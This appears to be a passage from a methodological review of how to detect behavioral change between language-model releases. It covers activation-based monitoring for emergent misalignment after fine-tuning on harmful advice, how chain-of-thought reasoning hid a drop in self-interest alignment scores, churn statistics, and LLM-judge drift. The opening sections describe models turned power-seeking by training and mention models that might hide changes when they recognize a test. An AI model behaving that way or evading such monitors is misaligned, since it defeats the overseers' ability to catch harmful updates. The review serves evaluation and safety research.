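The internal readings use a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). For each of seven traits, the researchers record a model's activations under instructions that express the trait and instructions that contradict it. They average the activations for each set of instructions and take the difference as the trait's direction. They then run 115 neutral prompts through a fine-tuned model and measure how far its average activations have moved along each direction.

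When Qwen was trained on 75% harmful advice, the power-seeking reading and the self-interest score with reasoning off (30.4 ÷ 42.9) each showed 71% of its full shift. The two matched less closely at lower shares of harmful advice. At 50%, the reading showed 49% of its full shift and the score 35%, though two training seeds alone differed by 16 percentage points on the power-seeking reading. The internal readings thus confirm that the weights had changed even though the score with reasoning on stayed almost the same.

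They are less informative about whether a change is harmful. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, although the model's answers on self-interest did not become less aligned. Nghiem and colleagues also found large internal shifts after harmless fine-tuning. Their monitor uses the pattern across all seven traits. On 468 checkpoints from training data not used to build it, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, but they expect that it may need recalibrating for other model designs or training methods. It also requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack, so they can only compare behavior under different settings, including with reasoning off where the developer allows it.

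### How much reasoning it takes

To find out how much reasoning conceals the change, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer.

| Maximum reasoning tokens | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest change, 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Self-interest change, 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |

At 75% harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the decline, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning. In a separate run, 256 tokens of meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, reduced the decline from 22.9 points to about 15, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 4.7. The filler result is uncertain because only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was significant.

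One possible explanation is that fine-tuning mainly changed how Qwen answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations. The model rarely seemed to reach a harmful position in its reasoning and then hide it in its answer. At 75% harmful, misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases.

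The score also depended on how the software handled unfinished answers. In the main experiments, if Qwen used all 8,000 tokens without answering, the software discarded the attempt and retried the question. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and no discarding, the score of the model trained on 75% harmful advice fell by a significant 4.4 points, compared with an insignificant 1.2 in the main experiment. The longest chains of reasoning may show more of the effects of the harmful training, so discarding them would make the model look better.

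These experiments also contain an unplanned retest. A limit of zero tokens gives the model the same prompt as switching its reasoning off, so three experiments made the same comparison at 75% harmful, finding declines of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. This 9.5-point range is wider than random variation in the answers would usually produce. The experiments ran at different times and with different limits on answer length, which may have contributed. Two samples from one session can therefore understate the error between sessions. Even the smallest decline is far larger than the 1.2 points with reasoning on.

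### From deliberate fine-tuning to ordinary updates

Null tests, minimum detectable changes and equivalence bounds apply to any update if the evaluator can sample both versions. Known-strength changes transfer less easily, because a given share of harmful examples does not have a fixed effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples also differed between models.

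*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that subtly incorrect advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously incorrect advice did. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. On finance, health and law, they saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers were incorrect, whereas Qwen with reasoning off changed clearly at 50%. This comparison is rough because their paper contradicts itself about the effect of smaller shares.

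The same modification can have a different measured effect in a new set-up. For the earlier study of cheaper ways to run models, Kaplan used measurements from a previous experiment to predict the quality loss from two known modifications. Both losses were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new test included harder mathematical problems. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the calibration when they change the questions or settings.

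In an ordinary update, unlike in these experiments, a developer may change the model's knowledge, style and safety training all at once. An outside evaluator can establish that behavior changed, but not which part of the update was responsible, because they have no reference model that received the same update without the questionable data. The experiments also did not cover larger models, commercial updates or a model that hides a change because it recognizes the test. They used only one training run for most shares of harmful data, so the jump between 75% and 90% could occur at a different share with another seed.

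An average over many kinds of behavior can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run across seven kinds, the overall score of the model trained on harmful advice fell by an insignificant 2.6 points, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study because of that result, and wrote new questions so that the same chance variation wouldn't affect both measurements. On the new questions, the score fell by 12.1 points. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance what an update will affect needs enough questions on each kind of behavior, and 30 per kind would often be too few.

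For capability benchmarks, evaluators can often obtain far more questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. They calibrated their test with changes that companies routinely make when running models. As null tests, they reran the model and changed the hardware or serving software. Accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, and their method correctly found no degradation. For real changes, they used compressed versions of the model that store numbers less precisely. The method detected a 1.73-point loss from compressing the weights and a 0.79-point loss from compressing the model's working memory. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it detected a 0.3-point loss with about 20,000 questions. None of these changes involved retraining, so the results show how sensitive the test is to small losses of accuracy,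 but not which abilities an update is likely to affect.

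## Question-by-question comparisons of successive releases

A model that rises from 70% to 73% on a 500-question benchmark answers 15 more questions correctly. The update may have corrected 15 wrong answers and introduced no new errors, or corrected 65 and introduced 50. The score is the same either way, but a customer who relied on the 50 answers that are now wrong would notice. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to compare the old and new answers to each question.

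With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the gain is roughly the square root of the number of changed answers, divided by the number of questions. This gives √15 ÷ 500, or 0.8 points, in the first case and √115 ÷ 500, or 2.1 points, in the second. The gain in the second case could easily be due to chance.

### Churn and negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Churn is the share of questions that flip in either direction. The net gain is the share of questions that are positive flips minus the share that are negative flips.

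Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4%. If the flips were evenly split, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused new errors on about 3%.

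Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that differed only in their random seed, so churn after an update is weak evidence that the new data or methods had any effect.

The number of negative flips depends on how accurate the two models are. To compare different updates, Yan and colleagues divide by the rate that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would produce:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

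Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended this work to language models in *MUSCLE*. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on HellaSwag. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong (negative flips). The net gain of 0.17 points implies that about 10.44% went from wrong to right, so roughly a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong. The relative negative flip rate is 0.52, which means the update turned about half as many right answers wrong as switching to an unrelated model of equal accuracy would have.

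Echterhoff and colleagues then trained the new model to imitate the old one wherever its own predictions were wrong. This cut negative flips by 40%, to 6.1%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The relative rate fell only from 0.52 to 0.41, so about half of the reduction in negative flips came from the higher accuracy.

Counting flips works less well when answers are not simply right or wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues counted any fall in a conversation summary's word-overlap score as a negative flip, and found rates of 33% to 55%. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would produce a rate of about 50%, so the count needs a threshold that separates real declines from trivial ones.

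### The Reliable Change Index

Psychotherapy researchers had the same problem with patients. A trial can show that patients improved on average without showing which of them improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing each patient's change by the error that the questionnaire would produce anyway:

Reliable Change Index = (second score − first score) ÷ standard error of the difference

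An index above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as reliable deterioration. If the standard error is right and the errors are normally distributed, a patient who has not changed has a 5% chance of falling outside these limits. Weir's threshold for lifters uses the same arithmetic. Jacobson and Truax added a second criterion, whether the patient had moved into the range of people without the disorder, because a patient can improve reliably and still be ill.

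The index depends on an accurate standard error. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) estimated this error from a control group, using the random variation in each person's empathy scores between conversations. For a language model, the obvious control is a repeat test of the old snapshot.

### Two updates and 2,000 questions

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to benchmark questions, treating each question as a patient and the update as the therapy. The study used 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Each version answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and a question's score was the share of answers that were correct.

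| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 37.0%, 38.6% | 44.9%, 47.7% |
| Net gain | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |

Most questions did not change reliably, but those that did often changed a lot. The median changed question gained or lost five correct answers out of ten in the Llama update and nine in the Qwen update. The two updates also affected different questions. Among the 431 questions that Cacioli could analyze for both, the index values correlated at only 0.11, so the changes were not mainly due to ambiguous questions that every model answers erratically.

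Cacioli also reports much higher churn, 62% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, after excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. This removed 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Excluding questions whose scores had not changed necessarily raises the churn among the rest, so the figures for all 2,000 questions are a better guide to how an update affects benchmark results.

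All four models are small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and Cacioli ran them with compressed weights and without extended reasoning. Churn in current frontier models could be higher or lower.

### How much of the churn is noise

Cacioli calculated one standard error for each pair of models and used it for every question. The standard error was 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, which gives thresholds of 0.167 and 0.107. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so for both pairs a difference counts as reliable if it is at least two answers in ten.

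That threshold is too low for the questions where a model's answers vary most. A model always gets most of the questions in this benchmark either right or wrong, and these questions lower the average standard error. If both versions have an even chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 ÷ 10 + 0.25 ÷ 10), or 0.22, more than twice the figure that Cacioli used for Llama. The next table shows how often two sets of ten answers would differ by various amounts if the model had not changed.

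| Chance of a correct answer | Differ by 2 or more | Differ by 3 or more | Differ by 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% or 90% | 24% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 46% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 4% |

A question that both releases have a 50% chance of answering correctly would therefore show a "reliable" change about half the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate would fall below 5% only if the threshold were a difference of at least five answers in ten.

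This affects the total less than individual questions, because few questions are so uncertain. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, rerunning an unchanged Llama model would flag about 150 of the 2,000 questions as changed, and rerunning an unchanged Qwen model about 70. Cacioli found several hundred changed questions for each update, so most of the changes are probably real. But an evaluator who found a difference of two answers on one question would have little reason to believe it was real.

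The exact number of questions on which Llama's results changed is unclear. Churn of 21.3% corresponds to 426 questions, but Cacioli also reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591 questions (29.6%). The sizes of the changes suggest that the larger count uses the stated threshold of two answers in ten and the smaller one a threshold of three. Calculating the standard error without the excluded questions would raise the threshold to three for Llama but leave it at two for Qwen, which would explain why only the Llama figures conflict. With a threshold of two for both, the minor Llama update changed results on slightly more questions than the larger Qwen update, although Qwen's changes were bigger.

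Cacioli checked the results against chance by randomly swapping the "old" and "new" labels 1,000 times and recounting the changes each time. For Qwen, the 95th percentile of these recounts was 299 in each direction. The 306 improvements exceeded it but the 254 deteriorations did not, so Cacioli concluded that chance could have produced that many deteriorations.

However, the check appears to test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations rather than measure noise, so it would not show whether either kind of change is real. Swapping the labels on one question turns an improvement into a deterioration but leaves the total number of changed questions the same. If 560 changed questions split at random, the 95th percentile in each direction would be about 299, which matches the published figure. The same calculation with 426 questions gives about 230, close to the 229 published for Llama.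 Cacioli compared the 229 with Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, which belong to the larger count. In the smaller count, Llama had about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither exceeds 229.

A null test would be more informative. An evaluator could collect two sets of ten answers to each question from the old version and count how many questions the index flags. Any additional questions flagged when comparing the old version with the new one would need an explanation other than random variation in the answers.

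Cacioli considers the analysis conservative because using separate standard errors for questions of different difficulty flagged even more changes. However, the extra changes could be false positives, so they don't show that the analysis is conservative. The single standard error is clearly too small for questions with a nearly even chance of being answered correctly.

### Regression toward the mean

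Regression toward the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, it will get at least eight of ten attempts right by luck about 5% of the time. Its next ten attempts will still average five correct. An evaluator who selects the questions with the highest scores in the earlier evaluation will therefore find that performance on some of them seems to have deteriorated, even if the model has not changed.

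Cacioli's results show this pattern in an extreme form. Of the 454 Llama questions that started with zero to two correct answers, 163 improved reliably and none deteriorated. Of the 187 that started with eight to ten, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Luck explains only part of this. A question that starts at two cannot fall by three. The analysis also excluded questions that stayed at zero or ten, so every remaining question that started at zero had to rise. Real changes can also produce the pattern. If two versions are good at somewhat different questions, the new version will tend to do worse on the questions the old version answered best.

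Lower scores on the questions the old version answered best therefore don't by themselves show that an update damaged the model's strongest areas. An evaluator can remove the part of the drop due to luck by using five of the old version's answers to each question to sort the questions and the other five to measure the change.

Cacioli points out that regression toward the mean cannot easily explain differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 improved on balance in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, with 0.66 improvements for every deterioration. Qwen 3 improved on balance in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, with a ratio of 0.80. In both updates, the differences between subjects were larger than chance would plausibly produce. Qwen 3's decline in law is less certain on its own. If law supplied a quarter of the model's changed questions, the ratio would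 correspond to about 62 improvements and 78 deteriorations, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

### One greedy answer or ten sampled ones

Most flip counts rely on one greedy (temperature-zero) answer per question. Cacioli compared this method with the index on 1,997 questions for the Llama update. Greedy answers flipped on 329 questions, and the index detected changes on 425. Both methods detected changes on 246 questions, so greedy answers missed 42% of the changes that the index detected.

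Greedy scoring flagged about 5% of the questions that the index classed as unchanged (83 questions). The paper's abstract gives the figure as 25% ("falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items"), but that is the share of greedy flips that the index did not confirm (83 of 329).

The two methods measure different things, so neither is correct for every purpose. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%, the greedy answer will usually stay correct, but a user who samples answers will see four times as many mistakes. If the chance falls from 52% to 48%, the greedy answer may flip, although a user who samples would hardly notice. Greedy flips are the right measure for a product that runs at temperature zero. Some of the changes that the index flags but greedy answers don't show will be false alarms.

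### An exact test for each question

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained small Qwen3 models to judge, before attempting a problem, whether they could solve it or should pass it to a stronger model. To find out whether this training had changed which problems the models could solve, they tested two model sizes, each trained in two ways, on 490 mathematics problems and 722 programming problems, which gave 4,848 comparisons.

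For each comparison, the researchers collected 32 answers from the model before training and 32 after. They applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the correct answers between the two sets at least this unevenly. The test uses only the results for that question, so it does not assume that all questions are equally noisy.

With 4,848 tests, a 5% error rate would produce up to 240 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Yang and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions below 5%. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests, and flags every question up to that rank.

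It flagged 32 of the 4,848 comparisons, or 0.7%, all of them in programming. A simpler measure also showed little change. The researchers labeled a problem solvable if at least one of five answers was correct, and 4.5% of these labels changed after training. Using the 32 answers from the untrained model, they calculated that 5.4% of labels would differ between two sets of five even without training, so the 4.5% is not evidence of a real effect.

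Yang and colleagues warn that accuracy on a question may have changed even if the test does not flag it. With 32 flagged comparisons, the cutoff is a p-value of about 0.0003. If the old model got 16 of 32 answers right, the new one would need to get at least 30 or at most 2 right to reach that cutoff. A real improvement from 50% to 80% would usually go unnoticed. The cutoff also loosens as accuracy changes on more of the other questions, so the same result on one question could count as a change after a major update but not after a minor one.

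Light additional training should alter a model much less than a new release does, so the contrast between 0.7% and Cacioli's 21% to 28% does not show that most of Cacioli's changes were false. The exact test would confirm many of the Qwen changes. At least half of the 560 changed questions changed by nine or ten answers out of ten, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001 or less. Those 280 questions, 14% of the benchmark, would all pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Smaller changes would be harder to confirm, because with ten answers per version the exact test needs a difference of at least five, even before correcting for the number of questions.

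An evaluator who wants a list of broken questions to investigate needs the exact test, or something like it, and many answers per question. Estimating the total churn only requires comparing the observed churn with the churn from a null test, without deciding which individual questions changed.

### Score changes across release lines

Evaluators often keep only total scores, which makes it impossible to calculate churn later. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each benchmark had 200 questions, each asked with three different prompts. Eight updates and five benchmarks gave 40 changes in score.

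Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, counting rises and falls alike, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% in one update and fell to 24.7% in the next. The five updates that kept model size constant still changed scores by an average of 7.7 points, so model size was not the main reason for the changes.

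An average of absolute changes is above zero even when nothing has changed, because random rises and falls cannot cancel. Fan and colleagues simulated models whose accuracy stayed constant across generations and found an average change of 2.2 points. They caution that the comparison with 8.0 is not a significance test. The simulation treats all answers as independent, but the real models answered the same questions each time, which reduces random differences. A model may also answer all three prompts alike, which increases them. Even if a model's answers to the three prompts were identical, the simulated average would rise only to about 3.8 points, so the conclusion that scores changed substantially seems safe.

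The changes are harder to interpret. Four of the five benchmarks were modified versions, and two of those used labels derived from simple rules. The software also cut off every answer after 64 tokens, even for a prompt that asked for reasoning, so a new version that reasons longer could lose points without becoming less truthful. Fan and colleagues recommend measuring again after each release instead of reusing an old score, and this advice holds whether the changes came from the models' behavior or the answer format.

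The answers to individual questions were not kept. A net change of 8 points means that at least 8% of the answers changed, but the actual figure could be several times higher.

### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could predict negative flips, they could send the riskiest requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict these flips for five updates of open models, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Each model gave one greedy answer per question.

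Sheng and Lu also tested the update from Llama 3 to 3.1. Accuracy on their 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions fell by 0.6 points, whereas Cacioli measured a gain of 1.6 points. The two studies used different selections of questions and different ways of generating answers. In Sheng and Lu's comparison, 277 answers changed from right to wrong and about 259 must have changed from wrong to right, so the standard error of the net change is about 0.8 points and the decline could be chance. Churn was much more consistent, at 18% for Sheng and Lu and 16% for Cacioli's greedy answers.

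Sheng and Lu tested two main kinds of warning sign: the new model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its own answer, and how differently the two versions scored the same text, for example how much lower a probability the old version gave the new version's answer. They measured how often each sign ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen question that did not flip. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect sign would score 1.

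On MMLU-Pro, low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version had answered correctly, but a deployed system usually does not know which questions those are. Across all questions, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. Comparing the versions added the most for programming and harder mathematics, where the comparison's score sometimes fell less without the correct answers. For one programming benchmark and update, it scored 0.80 with the correct answers and 0.76 without them. No sign was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

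Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version in three cases. Choosing those requests by comparing the versions raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one case, left it unchanged in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third. Returning a request to the old version restores an answer that the update broke, but it can also undo an improvement. The only clear gain amounted to three problems on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and Sheng and Lu had chosen the warning sign after seeing the results.

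## When the judge or the benchmark changes too

Comparing two releases question by question assumes that the questions and the scoring stay the same, which evaluators often cannot guarantee. The developer of an LLM judge may update or withdraw it, and the people who maintain a benchmark add, remove and correct questions. Either change can move a score even if the tested model has not changed.

### Scoring both sets of answers with both judges

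Suppose an LLM judge gives an old model's answers 62 out of 100 in March, and a new version of the judge gives a new model's answers 70 in June. To separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new model, the evaluator has both judges score both sets of answers, which takes only two more scores.

| | Old judge | New judge | Change of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 62 | 67 | +5 |
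| New answers | 64 | 70 | +6 |
| Change of model | +2 | +3 | |

Most of the 8-point gain, from 62 to 70, comes from the change of judge, but the exact split depends on which change is counted first. If the model changes first, the score rises to 64 under the old judge and then to 70 under the new one, so the model accounts for 2 points and the judge for 6. If the judge changes first, the old model's score rises to 67 and switching to the new model raises it to 70, so the judge accounts for 5 points and the model for 3.

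The leftover point is an interaction between judge and model, because the new judge raises the new answers' score by 1 point more than the old answers' score. The new judge may recognize a real improvement that the old judge missed, which would make 3 points the better estimate of the model's gain. Or it may favor the new model's style, perhaps because the same company trained both, which would make 2 points the better estimate. The four scores can't distinguish these explanations, but people could rate a sample of both sets of answers to help do so. The interaction may also be noise. If each of the two gains had a standard error of 0.9 points and their errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

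This design requires the old answers but not the old model. If the old judge is no longer available, only the 64 is missing, and the evaluator can still compare 67 with 70 because the same judge produced both. If the evaluator recorded the 62 but threw away the old answers, the old judge can still score the new answers, and the evaluator can compare 62 with 64. Without the old answers or the old judge, the evaluator has only 62 and 70 and cannot tell how much of the gain is real.

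### Five changes of judge

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much judges' scores change. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, usually three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, which has a scale of 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models, which Sunkavalli compared on the ENEM essays.

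In the next table, severity is the judge's average score minus the human average, so a negative number means the judge was harsher than the humans. Because of rounding, some shifts differ by a point from those calculated from the severities shown.

| Judges | Severity | Shift | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
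| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance. Their direction was unpredictable even within one product line, as one Sonnet update raised scores by 45 points and the next lowered them by 133. The judges were fairly consistent with themselves, and for nine of the twelve judges, one score per essay was enough to reach a reliability of 0.80. A judge can therefore have good test-retest reliability before and after an update even though the update changes every average score.

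The correlations hardly changed because raising or lowering every score by the same amount does not affect a correlation, as in the earlier example where every model gained 10 points. Two judges can therefore correlate equally well with human scores but disagree about how many essays deserve a pass.

Weighted kappa, the other measure of agreement in the table, penalizes the squared distance between two raters' scores. It depends on both the correlation and the difference in means:

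kappa = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here r is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the two raters' standard deviations, and d is the difference between their means. If r is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, kappa is 0.50 when the means are equal and 0.33 when they are one standard deviation apart.

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that updates would shift severity but leave kappa practically unchanged (a change of less than 0.02). The results refuted this, as no pair met the criterion and the 90% confidence interval for the change in kappa excluded zero in four of the five. The exception was the Llama pair, whose older judge was 30 points too generous and whose newer one was 40 points too harsh. The formula suggests an explanation, since kappa squares the difference and so penalizes these two errors almost equally. An evaluator who monitored only kappa could have missed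 a shift of 71 points.

These shifts may differ in size on other judging tasks. The judges gave scores without first writing out any reasoning. Sunkavalli accessed all of them through one hosting service, so changes in the serving software may have contributed to the shifts. The human scores are a rough standard because they came from essay-correction websites, with one set per essay. This affects the severity estimates more than the shifts, since both judges in a pair scored the same essays.

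### What anchor sets can repair

An anchor set is a fixed set of questions or answers that evaluators score in each evaluation so that they can put scores from different times on one scale. The simplest way to correct a judge's scores is to have people score the anchor answers, subtract their average from the judge's average, and then subtract that difference from all the judge's scores. The evaluator repeats this for each version of the judge.

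Re-scoring the same ENEM essays with Sonnet 4.6 instead of 4.5 would have made a school's students appear to decline by 133 points. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. The error of any one calibration has a standard deviation of 6.6 points. This means 95% of corrections would land within about 13 points of the truth, which is adequate for a shift of 133 points but not for one of 19.

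Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting it and requires no human scores. When both versions of a judge scored the same 20 essays, a paired test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Monitoring kappa instead detected even the 133-point shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

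Anchors can also show whether a falling score comes from the product or from the judge. In the system that Li (2026) describes in *Who Drifted*, the current judge regularly re-scores old answers that people have rated. Neither those answers nor the human ratings change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which shifted most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new answers, the system detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every twenty new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

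Too few anchors can also produce the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a judge that became harsher by 0.25, the sparse anchors led the system to attribute the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. The product's scores had triggered an alarm long before the anchors provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

Using several judges, as generalizability theory suggests, reduces the effect of an update to one of them but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges starts scoring 6 points higher, the average still rises by 2 points.

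### What calibration leaves uncorrected

Subtracting an offset corrects the average but not the judge's errors on individual answers. In Sunkavalli's study, the typical difference between a judge's score and the human score was 191 points before calibration, 167 after calibration with ten anchors, and 160 with 100. A formula that also adjusted the spread of scores reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining difference is error in the human scores, but it can still affect many pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. Calibration reduced these wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

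Adding a constant offset also fails to correct a judge's scores if the judge's severity depends on the quality of the answer. The judges scored the weakest fifth of ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Regression toward the mean accounts for some of this, because Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the same imperfect human scores that the judges were compared with. The English essays had two human raters, so Sunkavalli could sort by one rater's scores and compare the judges with the other's. The pattern persisted on two of the four essay topics, disappeared on one and reversed on one. Where it holds, a judge will understate the improvement from a weak model to a strong one.

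In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three ways a new judge can differ from an old one: it can be uniformly harsher or more lenient, rank answers differently, or stop distinguishing between them. They had older and newer versions of three open models score machine learning research proposals, and the effects of the updates differed sharply.

Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by only 0.11 standard deviations on average, which could be chance, so an evaluator who tracked only the average would probably conclude that nothing had changed. But Gemma 4 was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. In the two-by-two table, this would appear as a large interaction, because the new judge would exaggerate the difference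 between a weak model and a strong one.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and calibration cannot distinguish between proposals with identical scores. The model still wrote a specific critique of each one, so a person reading its comments might not have noticed that the scores were the same.

Changing the judge also changes which proposals rank highest. When Zhang and Yang switched judge versions, between 37% and 59% of the top 30% changed. Rerunning a single version also changes the selection, but the switch added 12 percentage points to that change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. So even for Qwen, correcting the average would not restore the old ranking.

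Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new judge is used. The evaluator first checks whether the scores still vary, and rejects the new judge if they don't. The evaluator then checks whether the ranking has changed by more than a rerun would explain. If it has, the evaluator re-scores the old answers or keeps the old judge. If the new judge passes both checks, the evaluator tests whether an offset would be enough to correct the new scores. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, though the audit gave sensible results on two later pairs of commercial models.

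The audit also shows how much the measured shift between judges depends on the choice of anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 anchor proposals but 0.73 stricter on the larger set. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, at 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the larger set. Anchors should therefore resemble the answers the judge will score, including answers as good as the newest model's.

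### Equating two versions of a benchmark

The same reasoning applies when the benchmark's questions change. The evaluator runs both the old and new models on both versions of the benchmark, which produces the same four-cell table. This is the most direct solution if the old model is still available.

Otherwise, the evaluator can use test equating, which examination boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The two papers share some anchor questions. Students' results on those questions show whether one group is more able, and any remaining difference in scores shows which paper was harder.

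Suppose an old model scored 70% on the old benchmark and a new model scores 66% on the revised one. On the questions that both versions share, the old model scored 70% and the new one 75%, so the new model is better and the revised benchmark is harder. To estimate how the old model would score on the revised benchmark, the evaluator can convert each score to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The scores on the shared questions become 0.85 and 1.10, so the new model is ahead by 0.25. The new model's 66% on the revised benchmark becomes 0.66, and subtracting 0.25 gives 0.41, which converts back to an expected score of 60% for the old model. A fair comparison uses this 60% instead of the old model's original 70%.

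This calculation assumes that the shared questions are representative and that exposure to them in training has not made them easier for the new model. The small number of shared questions also adds sampling error. If the models differ on 15 of 100 shared questions, the standard error of the 5-point gap is about 3.9 points. Adding new questions to the revised benchmark does not reduce this error, because only the shared ones connect the two versions.

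### Linking benchmarks through shared models

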